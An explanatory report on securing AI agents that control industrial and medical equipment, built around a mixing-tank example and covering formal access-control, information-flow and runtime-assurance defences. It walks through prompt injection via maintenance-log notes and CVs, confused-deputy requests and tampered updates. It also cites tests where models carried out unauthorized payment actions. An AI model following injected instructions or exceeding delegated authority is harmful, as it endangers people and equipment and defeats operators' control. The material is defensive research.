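# Securing AI systems that control critical equipment: trust boundaries and control authority

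## Control authority, trust boundaries and the places where AI holds control

Critical equipment, such as insulin pumps, cars, power stations and water works, could injure people or cut off an essential service if it failed. Securing the AI systems that control it involves dealing with who and what can influence it. Engineers automated such equipment long before the present wave of AI, mostly with software that follows fixed, explicit rules. AI systems now advise the operators of some of this equipment, adjust its settings or run it directly. Some of these systems also take in material that an ordinary controller never reads, such as emails, manuals and typed requests. In May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) wrote that mission-critical environments increasingly include agentic AI, which plans and takes actions.

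### The control loop and its safeguards

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes, unlike information technology (IT), which handles a company's documents and payments. The basic unit of OT is the control loop. In a heated mixing tank, for example, liquid enters through an inlet valve, a heater warms it and a motor stirs it. One sensor measures how full the tank is, and another measures the temperature. A controller compares each reading with its set point, the value the operator wants, such as 70% full or 60 °C. If the level is low, the controller opens the inlet valve until the level reaches the set point. The valve and the heater are actuators, the parts that act on the physical world.

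NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, uses these terms to describe control loops in general. Loops are often nested, so that a supervisory loop calculates the set point for a lower loop, and their cycles last from milliseconds to minutes. An insulin pump that sets doses using a glucose sensor has the same parts as the tank example, with a patient in place of the liquid.

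The tank's controller would probably be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and switches. Engineers load it with a program of logic, timing and arithmetic, which it runs repeatedly with little human involvement. Operators watch the process on a screen called the human-machine interface, where they can also change set points.

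To keep the tank from overflowing, the PLC also holds an interlock, a rule or device that blocks an action unless stated physical conditions hold. Suppose this interlock keeps the inlet valve shut once the level reaches 95%. The example is slightly adapted from *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026), which tests language models using its own rules for a mixing tank and sends no commands to real equipment. Those rules allow the command to open the inlet valve when the tank is 50% full and deny it at 96%. They allow the command to turn on the heater at 40 °C and deny it at 92 °C. In each pair the command is worded identically and only the state of the tank differs. Whoever or whatever checks a command therefore needs a true reading of the tank as well as the command's wording.

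A plant where an overflow would cause a fire or a toxic release may add a safety instrumented system, a separate controller whose only function is to bring the plant to a safe state. It has its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as a shut-off valve, and it acts when a reading passes a threshold that engineers set beforehand. These systems are usually found in chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants. They are valuable because they are independent of the ordinary controls and should keep working when those controls fail. Plants once kept them physically separate from everything else, but NIST also describes newer designs in which the safety system can communicate with the control system, sometimes inside a single vendor's device.

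### The layers of a plant, and the AI in each

Plant engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort their computers into layers, from the sensors and valves at level 0 up to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and eight partner agencies issued in December 2025, gives examples of AI at each layer.

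| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The devices supply data for training models or for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory systems for one process or line | Predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
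| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and archives of plant data | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary company IT | Language models and agents improve workflows; other AI analyses plant and business data together and looks for threats |

The table includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show how common each one is. Predictive models, which learn from past measurements to forecast or classify new ones, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, typically stay in the business layers and may work on data exported from the plant. CISA defines AI broadly enough to include the rule-based programs that PLCs have run for decades, and even some safety instrumented systems, but the guidance is mainly about machine learning, language models and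 agents.

The layer in which a model runs does not reliably indicate how much control it has. An anomaly detector inside a PLC may only be able to raise an alarm, while an agent on the business network with a connection to that PLC can change whatever the connection permits. Such connections already exist. Taukoor and colleagues cite an interface, built by Hofmann and others, through which a language model changes values on a spray-coating machine. The design has no safety check between the model and the controller, although its builders noted that one could be added there.

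### Being able to act and having the right to act

Now suppose the tank also has an AI system. Every few minutes it reads the sensor values and the latest notes in the maintenance log, then adjusts the set points. A note that the heater is due for cleaning might lead it to lower the temperature set point. The plant's managers let it set the level between 30% and 90% and the temperature between 40 °C and 70 °C.

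Those limits are part of its control authority, which consists of the power to change what equipment does and the limits within which the holder may change it. A program may be able to do far more than it has the right to do. The managers gave the AI the right to change two numbers within a range, but if the account it uses on the plant network can write any value to the PLC, the AI can also open the valve directly or request a level of 100%. This difference goes unnoticed in normal operation, but an outsider who gains influence over the AI gains everything the account can do, including sending commands that written policy forbids but the network accepts.

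Nobody should hold authority over a task that they cannot perform well, but competence does not confer the right to act. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give in industrial plants, scores competence and authority separately. A model may correctly recognise that a reactor has lost its cooling and still propose a step that exceeds its delegated authority or relies on a suspect flow reading. Under the framework's rules, authority can shrink during an incident, for instance when the evidence degrades, but it cannot grow just because the model claims that a broader action is necessary. The rule also makes sense for security, since a manipulated model can argue for more power as fluently as a sound one.

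A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or commands must be checked because the two sides deserve different degrees of trust. The term comes from ordinary software design. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the line between the public internet and a private network and the lines between separate programs on one computer. A request that crosses a trust boundary often needs authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorization, which establishes whether they may have what they ask for. Data may need to be validated or kept out altogether. At the tank, one boundary lies between the maintenance log and the AI, because outside contractors write in the log. Another lies between the AI and the PLC. The wire from the level sensor is a third, although many designs accept its readings without checking them.

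### Five degrees of authority

AI systems that "control" equipment can hold very different powers, and five degrees are worth keeping apart.

At the lowest degree of control authority, the AI gives advice. For example, it suggests lowering a tank's temperature, and an operator decides whether to do so. The recommendations to operators at level 3 of the Purdue table belong in this category. How well this arrangement protects the equipment depends on how closely the operator pays attention.

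In the second degree, the AI changes set points within limits, as the tank's AI does. The PLC still decides when to open the valve, and the interlock still applies. A bad set point can spoil a batch or waste energy, but it should not flood the floor if the limits are stored where the AI cannot change them and the engineers chose them well. Choosing them well matters a lot in medicine, where a range wide enough for every patient may include a dangerous dose for one of them.

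An AI that commands actuators has more authority, because it opens the inlet valve or switches on the heater itself. The ordinary control loop no longer smooths out its mistakes, so only the interlock and, if there is one, the safety instrumented system remain to protect against them. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

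An AI with the fourth degree can rewrite control logic, the program inside the PLC. The tank's interlock is part of that program, so the AI could delete the 95% rule and any range check the PLC performs on set points. Researchers already use language models to generate PLC programs. If an engineer reviews each program before loading it, the AI is only giving advice. It reaches the fourth degree once it can load programs itself. CISA expects vendors to offer increasingly sophisticated devices with AI capabilities "for engineering and modifying control".

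The last place where AI can hold control is the safety function, which decides whether to shut the plant down or let it run. An AI in this role removes the final automatic protection if it wrongly lets the plant run, and it can cut off a service people depend on if it shuts the plant down too readily. The December 2025 guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It is less strict about other kinds of AI, since its table includes small predictive models that help maintain a safe state at level 1.

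Misra and colleagues use a scale with three levels: advisory, supervised and constrained autonomous. A supervised model proposes bounded corrections for a person to approve, and a constrained autonomous one works within a fixed set of actions and a fixed operating envelope. Their scale mostly measures how much a person must approve, whereas the five degrees measure what the AI can touch, so a full description of a system needs both. For example, an AI that opens valves only after an operator confirms each command acts directly on equipment but under close supervision. One that adjusts set points all night with nobody watching has less direct control of the equipment but more freedom to act without approval.

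### Language-model agents and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending an email, querying a database or writing a new set point. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective article without new experiments, describes how a small misreading that would once have produced a wrong sentence can, in an agent, modify data, alter permissions or start an irreversible process.

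In prompt injection, someone with no authority to instruct a model redirects it by placing text or images in its input. That person often never interacts with the system directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

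Text in an applicant's CV can act as an instruction to a language model because the recruiter's instructions and the CV reach the model as one stream of text. A database engine can keep commands and stored values apart, so a properly written query never executes a customer's name as a command. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train models to prioritise the proper instructions, mark untrusted passages or search for suspicious ones. David C expects these measures to lower the risk but never to remove it the way separating commands from data did for databases.

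Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could whistle control tones into the handset. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts that the remedy was a redesigned network, standard from the 1980s, that sent control signals on a separate channel, where callers' whistling had no effect. Nobody has yet found an equivalent way to separate control signals from data inside a language model, which is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

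Agents have the same weakness and give attackers more ways to exploit it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners, counts an agent's tools, outside data sources and stored memory as additions to its attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to get in.

### Four routes to influence over the tank

An outsider can affect the tank without breaking into the PLC by using any of four routes, each involving material or people that the plant already lets in. The routes cross different trust boundaries, so a check that blocks one can leave the other three open.

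A contractor, or someone using a contractor's account, could hide instructions for the AI in a note in the tank's maintenance log. If the injection works, the AI might raise the level set point to 90%, the top of its range. The interlock would not act, because it trips at 95%, and the tank would run fuller than anyone intended. The result is worse if the range is set only in the AI's instructions, since the injected text could also lead the AI to ignore that limit. A set point of 100% would then reach the PLC, and the interlock would be the first thing to stop the filling.

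An attacker can mislead a controller without using language, by feeding it wrong readings so that its correct logic produces a wrong action. This is called false data injection, and it threatens a plain PLC as much as an AI. Suppose the level sensor reports 50% when the tank is 96% full. The AI concludes that the tank has plenty of room, and the PLC opens the valve because the reported level is below its set point. If the interlock relies on the same sensor, it permits this, and the tank overflows even though all the software worked as designed. A safety instrumented system with its own level sensor could still catch the error, but another program checking the same false reading could not.

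A user acting beyond their role has a genuine account but attempts something the role doesn't permit. For example, a trainee at the plant may be allowed to ask the AI for yesterday's temperatures, but instead asks it to raise the temperature set point and says the supervisor has agreed. If the AI complies, it becomes a confused deputy, because it lets the trainee use authority that belongs to the supervisor. Taukoor and colleagues treat such claims of approval as a separate hazard class, because an AI can recognise that a message contains a claim without knowing whether the claim is true. The AI would need to learn who is asking, and what that person may change, from a source other than the message.

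An attacker who compromises a component or update alters part of the system before or during its service. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate AI data, models and deployment software to produce wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures. It also notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. At the tank, a tampered model update could push the set points to the edge of their range every night, even with genuine maintenance notes and accurate sensors. A tampered PLC update would be more serious because it could remove the 95% rule itself, and then no limit on the AI would keep the tank from overflowing.

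## Formal security models of who may command what

The contractor's note and the trainee's request both reach the tank through channels the plant opened on purpose. Designers of shared computers faced the same problem around 1970, when people with very different rights began running programs on one machine. They developed formal models, which are exact rules about which people and programs may do what to which data, along with arguments for what follows if a computer always applies them. Much recent work on securing language-model agents adapts these models.

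### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the work of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share a computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account. A barrier around the machine cannot stop such a user, so the mechanism that controls running programs has to provide the defence.

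The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. Anderson draws the list as a matrix, with those who act in the rows and the things they act on in the columns. A matrix for the mixing tank might look like this:

| | Maintenance log | Sensor readings | Set points | Inlet valve | PLC program |
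|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | read, write | none | none | none | none |
| Trainee | read | read | none | none | none |
| AI | read | read | write, within limits | none | none |
| Operator | read, write | read | write | open, close | none |
| Engineer | read | read | write | open, close | replace |

Such a mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, so that they can be sure the checks work in every case. Anderson found that a commercial operating system of the time failed these requirements. It suspended its memory checks while it worked on a user's behalf, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify.

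Several plausible designs for the tank fail in the same ways. Limits that exist only in the AI's instructions are not tamper-proof, and an account that can also write directly to the valve bypasses the check. A second language model that reviews the first one's commands is too complex to test completely. A deterministic gate is ordinary program code outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed command by fixed rules. It can meet all three requirements if the AI has no other path to the PLC. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that agents in general work this way, with the model proposing actions and something outside it authorizing them.

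Anderson's concept of the monitor assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protect the machine, that communications are protected and that the hardware works. Those assumptions cover the wire from the tank's level sensor, so even a perfect monitor could act on a false reading if they fail.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that security engineers still use. Under one of these, least privilege, every program and user has only the rights its job requires, which limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. An AI account that can write any value to the PLC violates this principle even if the AI never misuses that access.

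Complete mediation means checking authority on every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It requires reliably identifying the source of each request, and it makes it suspect to reuse the result of an earlier check. For example, if managers narrow the AI's permitted range during an incident, a gate that still uses that morning's approval will pass commands they have since forbidden.

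Saltzer and Schroeder also advise refusing anything not explicitly permitted, because a mistake in the rules then shows up quickly as a wrongful refusal. That works well for files, but in a plant a refusal can also do harm, for instance by blocking a command to close the inlet valve. Engineers therefore have to decide for each command what should happen when the gate refuses it or breaks down.

### Integrity levels and the maintenance note

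The access matrix lets the AI set the tank's level to 90% whether the idea came from the operator or from a stranger's note. To tell these cases apart, a monitor needs information about what has influenced the AI. Integrity levels, which are labels for how far data or a program can be trusted not to have been tampered with, provide that information.

The Biba model of 1977, which grew out of work on military computers, gives an integrity level to every program and every item of data. Under the model's strict rules, a program may read only data at or above its own level and change only data at or below it. It also may not call on a program at a higher level, which stops it from getting a more trusted program to do its work.

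A more flexible version, the low-water-mark rule, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to match. After p reads d, its new level is the smaller of i(p) and i(d). The rule on writing stays the same. Suppose the plant uses two levels, high and low, and labels the set points, the valve and the sensor readings high. It labels the maintenance log low because outside contractors write in it. One cycle of the AI's work then goes as follows:

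1. The AI starts at the high level, with only the operator's instructions in its context.
2. It reads the level sensor. The smaller of high and high is high, so it could still write a set point.
3. It reads the note in the log. The smaller of high and low is low, and the AI drops to low.
4. It proposes a level set point of 90%. The set point is high and the AI is now low, so the monitor refuses. It would refuse a command to the valve for the same reason, even if the matrix allowed one.

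A harmless note lowers the AI's level as much as a malicious one, so the monitor doesn't need to detect attacks. Relaying the note through other programs doesn't help an attacker either. Both versions of the model come with a short proof that if information can pass from one item to another through any chain of programs, the last item's level is no higher than the first's.

Under this protection, an AI that has read one note can do little more than write suggestions for the operator until the plant restarts it with a clean context. Biba warned in his report that a program could lose the access it needs to do its work in this way, and that only a restart would restore it. An agent with stored memory may not recover even after a restart, because the memory has to keep the low label of any note that went into it.

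The model also has a looser variant, the ring policy, in which programs keep their level whatever they read and must validate the data themselves. An agent that reads the log and keeps full access to the set points in effect follows this policy. The policy suits a program if engineers can inspect its validation code, but it does not suit a language model, which cannot reliably tell reports from commands.

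### Endorsement, and what the check must verify

Some notes should affect how the tank is run. For example, a note that the heater is due for cleaning may be a good reason to run it cooler. Endorsement is a deliberate, checked step that lets low-integrity data such as this note influence a high-integrity action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as allowing selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose.

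In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned a long-standing business practice for handling records into a security model. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their complaint that security research had favoured military secrecy over the integrity that commerce needs. They based their policy on well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. In a well-formed transaction, people change the protected records only by running certified procedures, which take the records from one valid state to another and either convert raw input into a valid entry or reject it. Separation of duties keeps the person who certifies a procedure from also running it.

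Now suppose someone writes in the note that the heater needs cleaning, and the AI proposes lowering the temperature set point from 60 °C to 50 °C until it is cleaned. A deterministic gate could act as the certified procedure for this change. It should identify the note's author from the login records, because a writer can put any name on a note. It should also confirm that the author's role covers the subject, since a contractor who services heaters has no authority over the tank's fill level. The gate should accept only a fixed kind of answer from the note, such as yes or no to whether the heater needs cleaning, so that no free text passes through.

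The gate must separately check that the proposed temperature lies within the managers' range, which it must read from a place the AI cannot change. The command must also suit the tank's present state, according to readings that came from neither the note nor the AI's summary of it. The approval should expire so that nobody can use an old note to cool the tank. It should cover only this command and leave the AI at the low level, because otherwise a single harmless note would restore the AI's authority over everything else. The gate then logs the note, its author, the readings and the rule it applied.

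A false report can pass all of these checks. If the contractor lies about the heater, the tank runs 10 degrees cooler than it needs to. Endorsement limits the lie's effect to this permitted change, which helps only if the change is tolerable.

### The confused deputy

The trainee who wants a higher temperature poses a different problem, because the AI has the right to change it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there, which turned users' source code into runnable programs, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive their debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

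The compiler's code had been correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission, with no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources.

Capabilities remove the need to switch. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. The ticket both names the object and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a ticket for the output file. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not designate it as the output file, even if they knew its name.

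In the tank example, the trainee's session would give the AI a ticket only to read past temperatures. Even if the AI believed the story about the supervisor's approval, it could not change the set point. This works only if the AI's own ticket for routine adjustments is kept out of the trainee's session. A running agent that holds both tickets could use its own to carry out the trainee's request, which is the same flaw Hardy's compiler had.

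Capabilities don't solve the problem of the maintenance note, because the AI needs its capability for the set points during the same cycle in which it reads the log. Who holds a right is a separate question from what has influenced its use, though the two are closely related. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that access-control and capability systems are fundamentally different. They also formally defined freedom from confused-deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity.

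### Agent frameworks that check the tool but not the authority

Developers usually build agents on a framework, ready-made code that passes the model's requests to its tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools the model can use, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating, a term largely unrelated to Hardy's tickets. By default, none has a fixed check on whether a particular call, with its particular values, is authorized.

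A framework of this kind typically checks that a tool exists and that its inputs have the right format. An attacker's bank account number would pass the format check. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code carried out an unauthorized change of payout account, and a companion test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex. At the tank, a set-point tool with the same gap would accept 100% because the value is a number.

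Mellafe Zuvic built a gate called ScopeGate to fill the gap. It allows a call only if the tool is on a list, restricted inputs match approved values, any payment is below a ceiling and, where the rules require it, the call carries a key that prevents repeats. It blocks all other calls, including those that trigger an error in the gate. It blocked all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set and all 29 unauthorized attempts by an attacking model that saw the reasons for each refusal. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

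These results come from small samples of payment tasks and were reported by ScopeGate's own designer. An early version also let through an amount that was not a valid number, because it checked only whether the amount was too high. The repaired version requires a valid number within the allowed range. A gate for temperatures needs the same check.

ScopeGate's rules must come from the operator and never from a model's output, even indirectly, because text that corrupts a command could also corrupt the rule used to check it. The published decision procedure checks the tool, its values and the repeat key, but not who made the request, so a plant would have to load separate rules for the trainee and the supervisor.

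A related test of 27 models suggests how much the gate matters. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models, although some models in both groups had very high rates.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Information-flow control tracks labels through a computation and uses them to allow or refuse actions. It applies the idea behind Biba's rules to individual values as well as whole programs. If an agent combines a trusted value with an untrusted one, the result is untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES, two prominent systems of this type, build on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. One language model plans and never receives untrusted text, while the other processes untrusted text and has no tools.

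Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, the planning model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. Suppose the operator asks the AI to set the temperature that the maintenance log recommends. The program would fetch the log, have a second model extract the number, and write it to the set point. Text in the log cannot add a step that opens a valve, because the planning model finishes the plan before the program fetches the log.

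The note can still supply a bad number. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. If the policy accepts set points only from the operator, CaMeL would block the call because the number came from the log.

The protection weakens when untrusted data determines whether a step happens. In the plan "if the heater needs cleaning, set 50 °C", the 50 comes from the operator's request, but the contractor's note determines whether the temperature changes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering, and its design permits it. The design also inherits a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value labelled trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

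Under the stricter approach in *SPA* (2026), every step inside a branch inherits the label of the condition that led to it. The change to 50 °C would then count as low-integrity and need endorsement.

CaMeL also treats the initial request as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this as one of three gaps, along with manipulated output and side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run. CaMeL would turn the trainee's request into an orderly plan to raise the temperature, and only a policy that accounted for the trainee's role would stop it.

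### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

An agent that must write its whole plan in advance cannot easily respond to what it finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, so the conversation keeps its high trust label.

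FIDES can also label the parts of a command separately. For a message, the policy may require that the decision to send it and the recipient come from trusted data, but allow the text to come from a web page. The planner can also query an isolated model about hidden data and restrict the answer, for example to yes or no. A yes-or-no answer stays untrusted, but its label records that it holds only one bit. A policy may then let it influence an important action, on the grounds that one bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

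That reasoning applies better to office work than to the tank. A yes or no can't contain a new command, but it can be wrong, and if the question is whether to open the valve, one wrong bit is enough to cause harm. The possible harm depends on what the equipment does with the answer, however short the answer is.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, the benchmark counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real.

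Security cost a good deal of usefulness, even when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Under the same policies, FIDES had a task completion rate about eight percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's on average, and 16 points higher with the stronger model o1. Many of its failures were intentional. Some banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent. Plant operators who want their AI to follow maintenance notes would run into the same refusals.

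The perfect security score also depended on well-placed labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but no plant has a list of the fields its attackers will use. They also left the restricted yes-or-no answers out of the tested version, so the results don't measure how safe that form of endorsement is.

### Where the guarantees end

Low labels tend to spread as agents share results and pass work to one another. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured this label creep in simulated multi-agent systems. The loss of usefulness correlated with how the agents were connected (up to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and the number of agents and the distribution of tools also mattered. Better layouts reduced the loss but could not eliminate it, so such systems will still need controlled ways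 of relaxing labels.

Part of the difficulty is that the language model blends text from many sources, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies precise tracking of labels through that process as a remaining challenge. The cautious solution is to give every output the lowest label among its inputs, as Costa and colleagues do. At the tank, one contractor's remark about the paintwork would then lower the label of every set point the AI proposed afterwards.

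*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the lost usefulness by delaying decisions. Its monitor surrounds the whole virtual machine in which an agent runs, so it also catches the effects of any script the agent writes, which a check on named tools would miss. The monitor holds doubtful actions until a language model or a person approves or rejects them, and meanwhile the agent continues with a provisional copy of its files. On AgentDojo, this cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent stayed about as useful as an unprotected one. Refusing every doubtful action outright gave similar security, but the agent then completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks.

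Hempel and colleagues guarantee confinement, meaning that no effect leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it. They do not guarantee that the monitor releases the right ones, since the language model that judges doubtful cases can be misled. Much of their gain also comes from letting the agent continue on a copy, which is not possible with a physical tank. The monitor cannot discard liquid that has flowed in as it would a draft file, so it must decide whether to release a valve command before the valve acts.

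Controls that are each sound can still leave a gap between them. *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives the example of an approval that covers one exact action but comes after a compromised adapter has discarded the record of where the data came from. In a plant, the adapter would be any software that translates the AI's request into the PLC's own format. If the translation drops that record, the gate next to the PLC receives a well-formed set point and cannot detect that a contractor's note led to it.

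The models take the policy and the labels as given. If an engineer enters 96% in the policy instead of 90%, even a tamper-proof monitor will enforce 96% on every command. The plant labelled its level sensor high-integrity, so a wrong reading from a false data injection attack passes every rule and is allowed to influence the valve. Biba's proof still holds, because it covers only how labelled information moves, not whether the information is true.

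A permitted value can be harmful even when the policy is correct and the labels are accurate. For example, a tank level of 90% may be safe on most days but dangerous when an operator is about to add an ingredient that makes the mixture foam. A gate can block that value only if its rules cover how the tank behaves as well as who sent the command.

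## Control theory: limiting the harm an untrusted controller can do

Engineers can use control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, to limit the harm from a controller that nobody has verified, even one that an attacker has taken over. For example, whether opening a tank's inlet valve will flood the floor depends on quantities that control theory works with, such as how fast the tank fills, how quickly the valve closes and how far off the level sensor may be. The limit applies only while certain assumptions about the sensors, valves and wiring hold, so an attacker may target those components instead.

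### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the Simplex architecture, a design for running software that is too complex to prove safe. It pairs a high-performing but unverified main controller with a simpler, verified fallback that performs less well. A decision module monitors the equipment and switches to the fallback before the equipment leaves the safe operating region, the set of physical states from which the fallback can still keep it out of danger. For the tank, the AI would be the main controller, a few lines of code that shut the inlet valve would be the fallback, and a deterministic gate would decide between them.

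*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, and check its output in one quick pass. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the system always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program contains.

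Controllers are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check what state the command would lead to. The system carries out a command, even a wrong one, if the fallback can handle the resulting state, and rejects any command that might lead to a state the fallback can't handle.

Sha's examples include a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify a patient, yet the pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can stabilise.

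The argument holds whether the main controller misbehaves because of a bug, poor training or an injected instruction. For the design to work, engineers must verify that faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the fallback or the switch, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have planned for. Sha wrote mainly about faults, however, and the first property is much harder to ensure against an attacker, who may search for a way to rewrite the switch.

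### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Before an aircraft flies, aviation authorities normally want evidence that each piece of its software will work. This evidence is difficult to produce for a neural network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually cited as F3269, describes runtime assurance, which supervises such software in flight and can replace or supplement the usual evidence. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the approach back to Simplex in their paper *ASTM F3269*.

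The standard calls the unverified part the complex function. A safety monitor watches either this function or the aircraft and can order a switch to a recovery function. An input manager checks the data before the monitor uses it. The designer has to set the predefined bounds, which are the limits of acceptable behaviour, and a trigger threshold inside them at which the recovery function takes over. The system has failed if it crosses the predefined bounds, so the gap between them and the threshold has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

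ASTM restricts operation to conditions that both the monitor and the recovery function cover, because neither is useful without the other. Designers must also prevent chattering, in which control switches rapidly back and forth, and keep false alarms to an acceptable rate.

One of the standard's examples is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, in which the unassured component is the pilot. The pilot flies until a crash is imminent. An autopilot then performs a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear. In another example, the unassured component is a machine-learning autopilot, with an automatic recovery function as the first backup and the human pilot as the second.

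This arrangement lets developers prove the safety of simpler parts instead of the complex function. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the assurance level that the complex function's task demands, up to the highest level for the most safety-critical tasks. Developers can then change the learned component after certification with much less repeated work, which suits AI models because they are updated often.

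### The barrier condition

Simplex waits until the state is close to a boundary and then replaces the controller. Engineers can also tighten the limits on a command gradually as the boundary approaches. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory, which centres on this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here h measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a tank whose level L must not pass 95%, h is 95 − L. The term dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes over time t, which is negative while the tank fills. Engineers choose the function α, which converts the remaining margin into the fastest permitted loss of margin. It must be zero when h is zero and increase as h increases.

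Suppose the engineers choose α(h) = 0.1h, with time in seconds. At 80%, the margin is 15 points, so the level may rise by up to 1.5 points a second. The maximum rate falls to 0.5 points a second at 90%, 0.2 at 93% and zero at 95%, so a level that starts below 95% never passes it.

A safety filter applies this rule to each command. If the AI's command k satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the equipment the permitted command u closest to k, found by minimising ½‖u − k‖². At 93%, for example, it would partly close a valve that the AI had commanded to be fully open.

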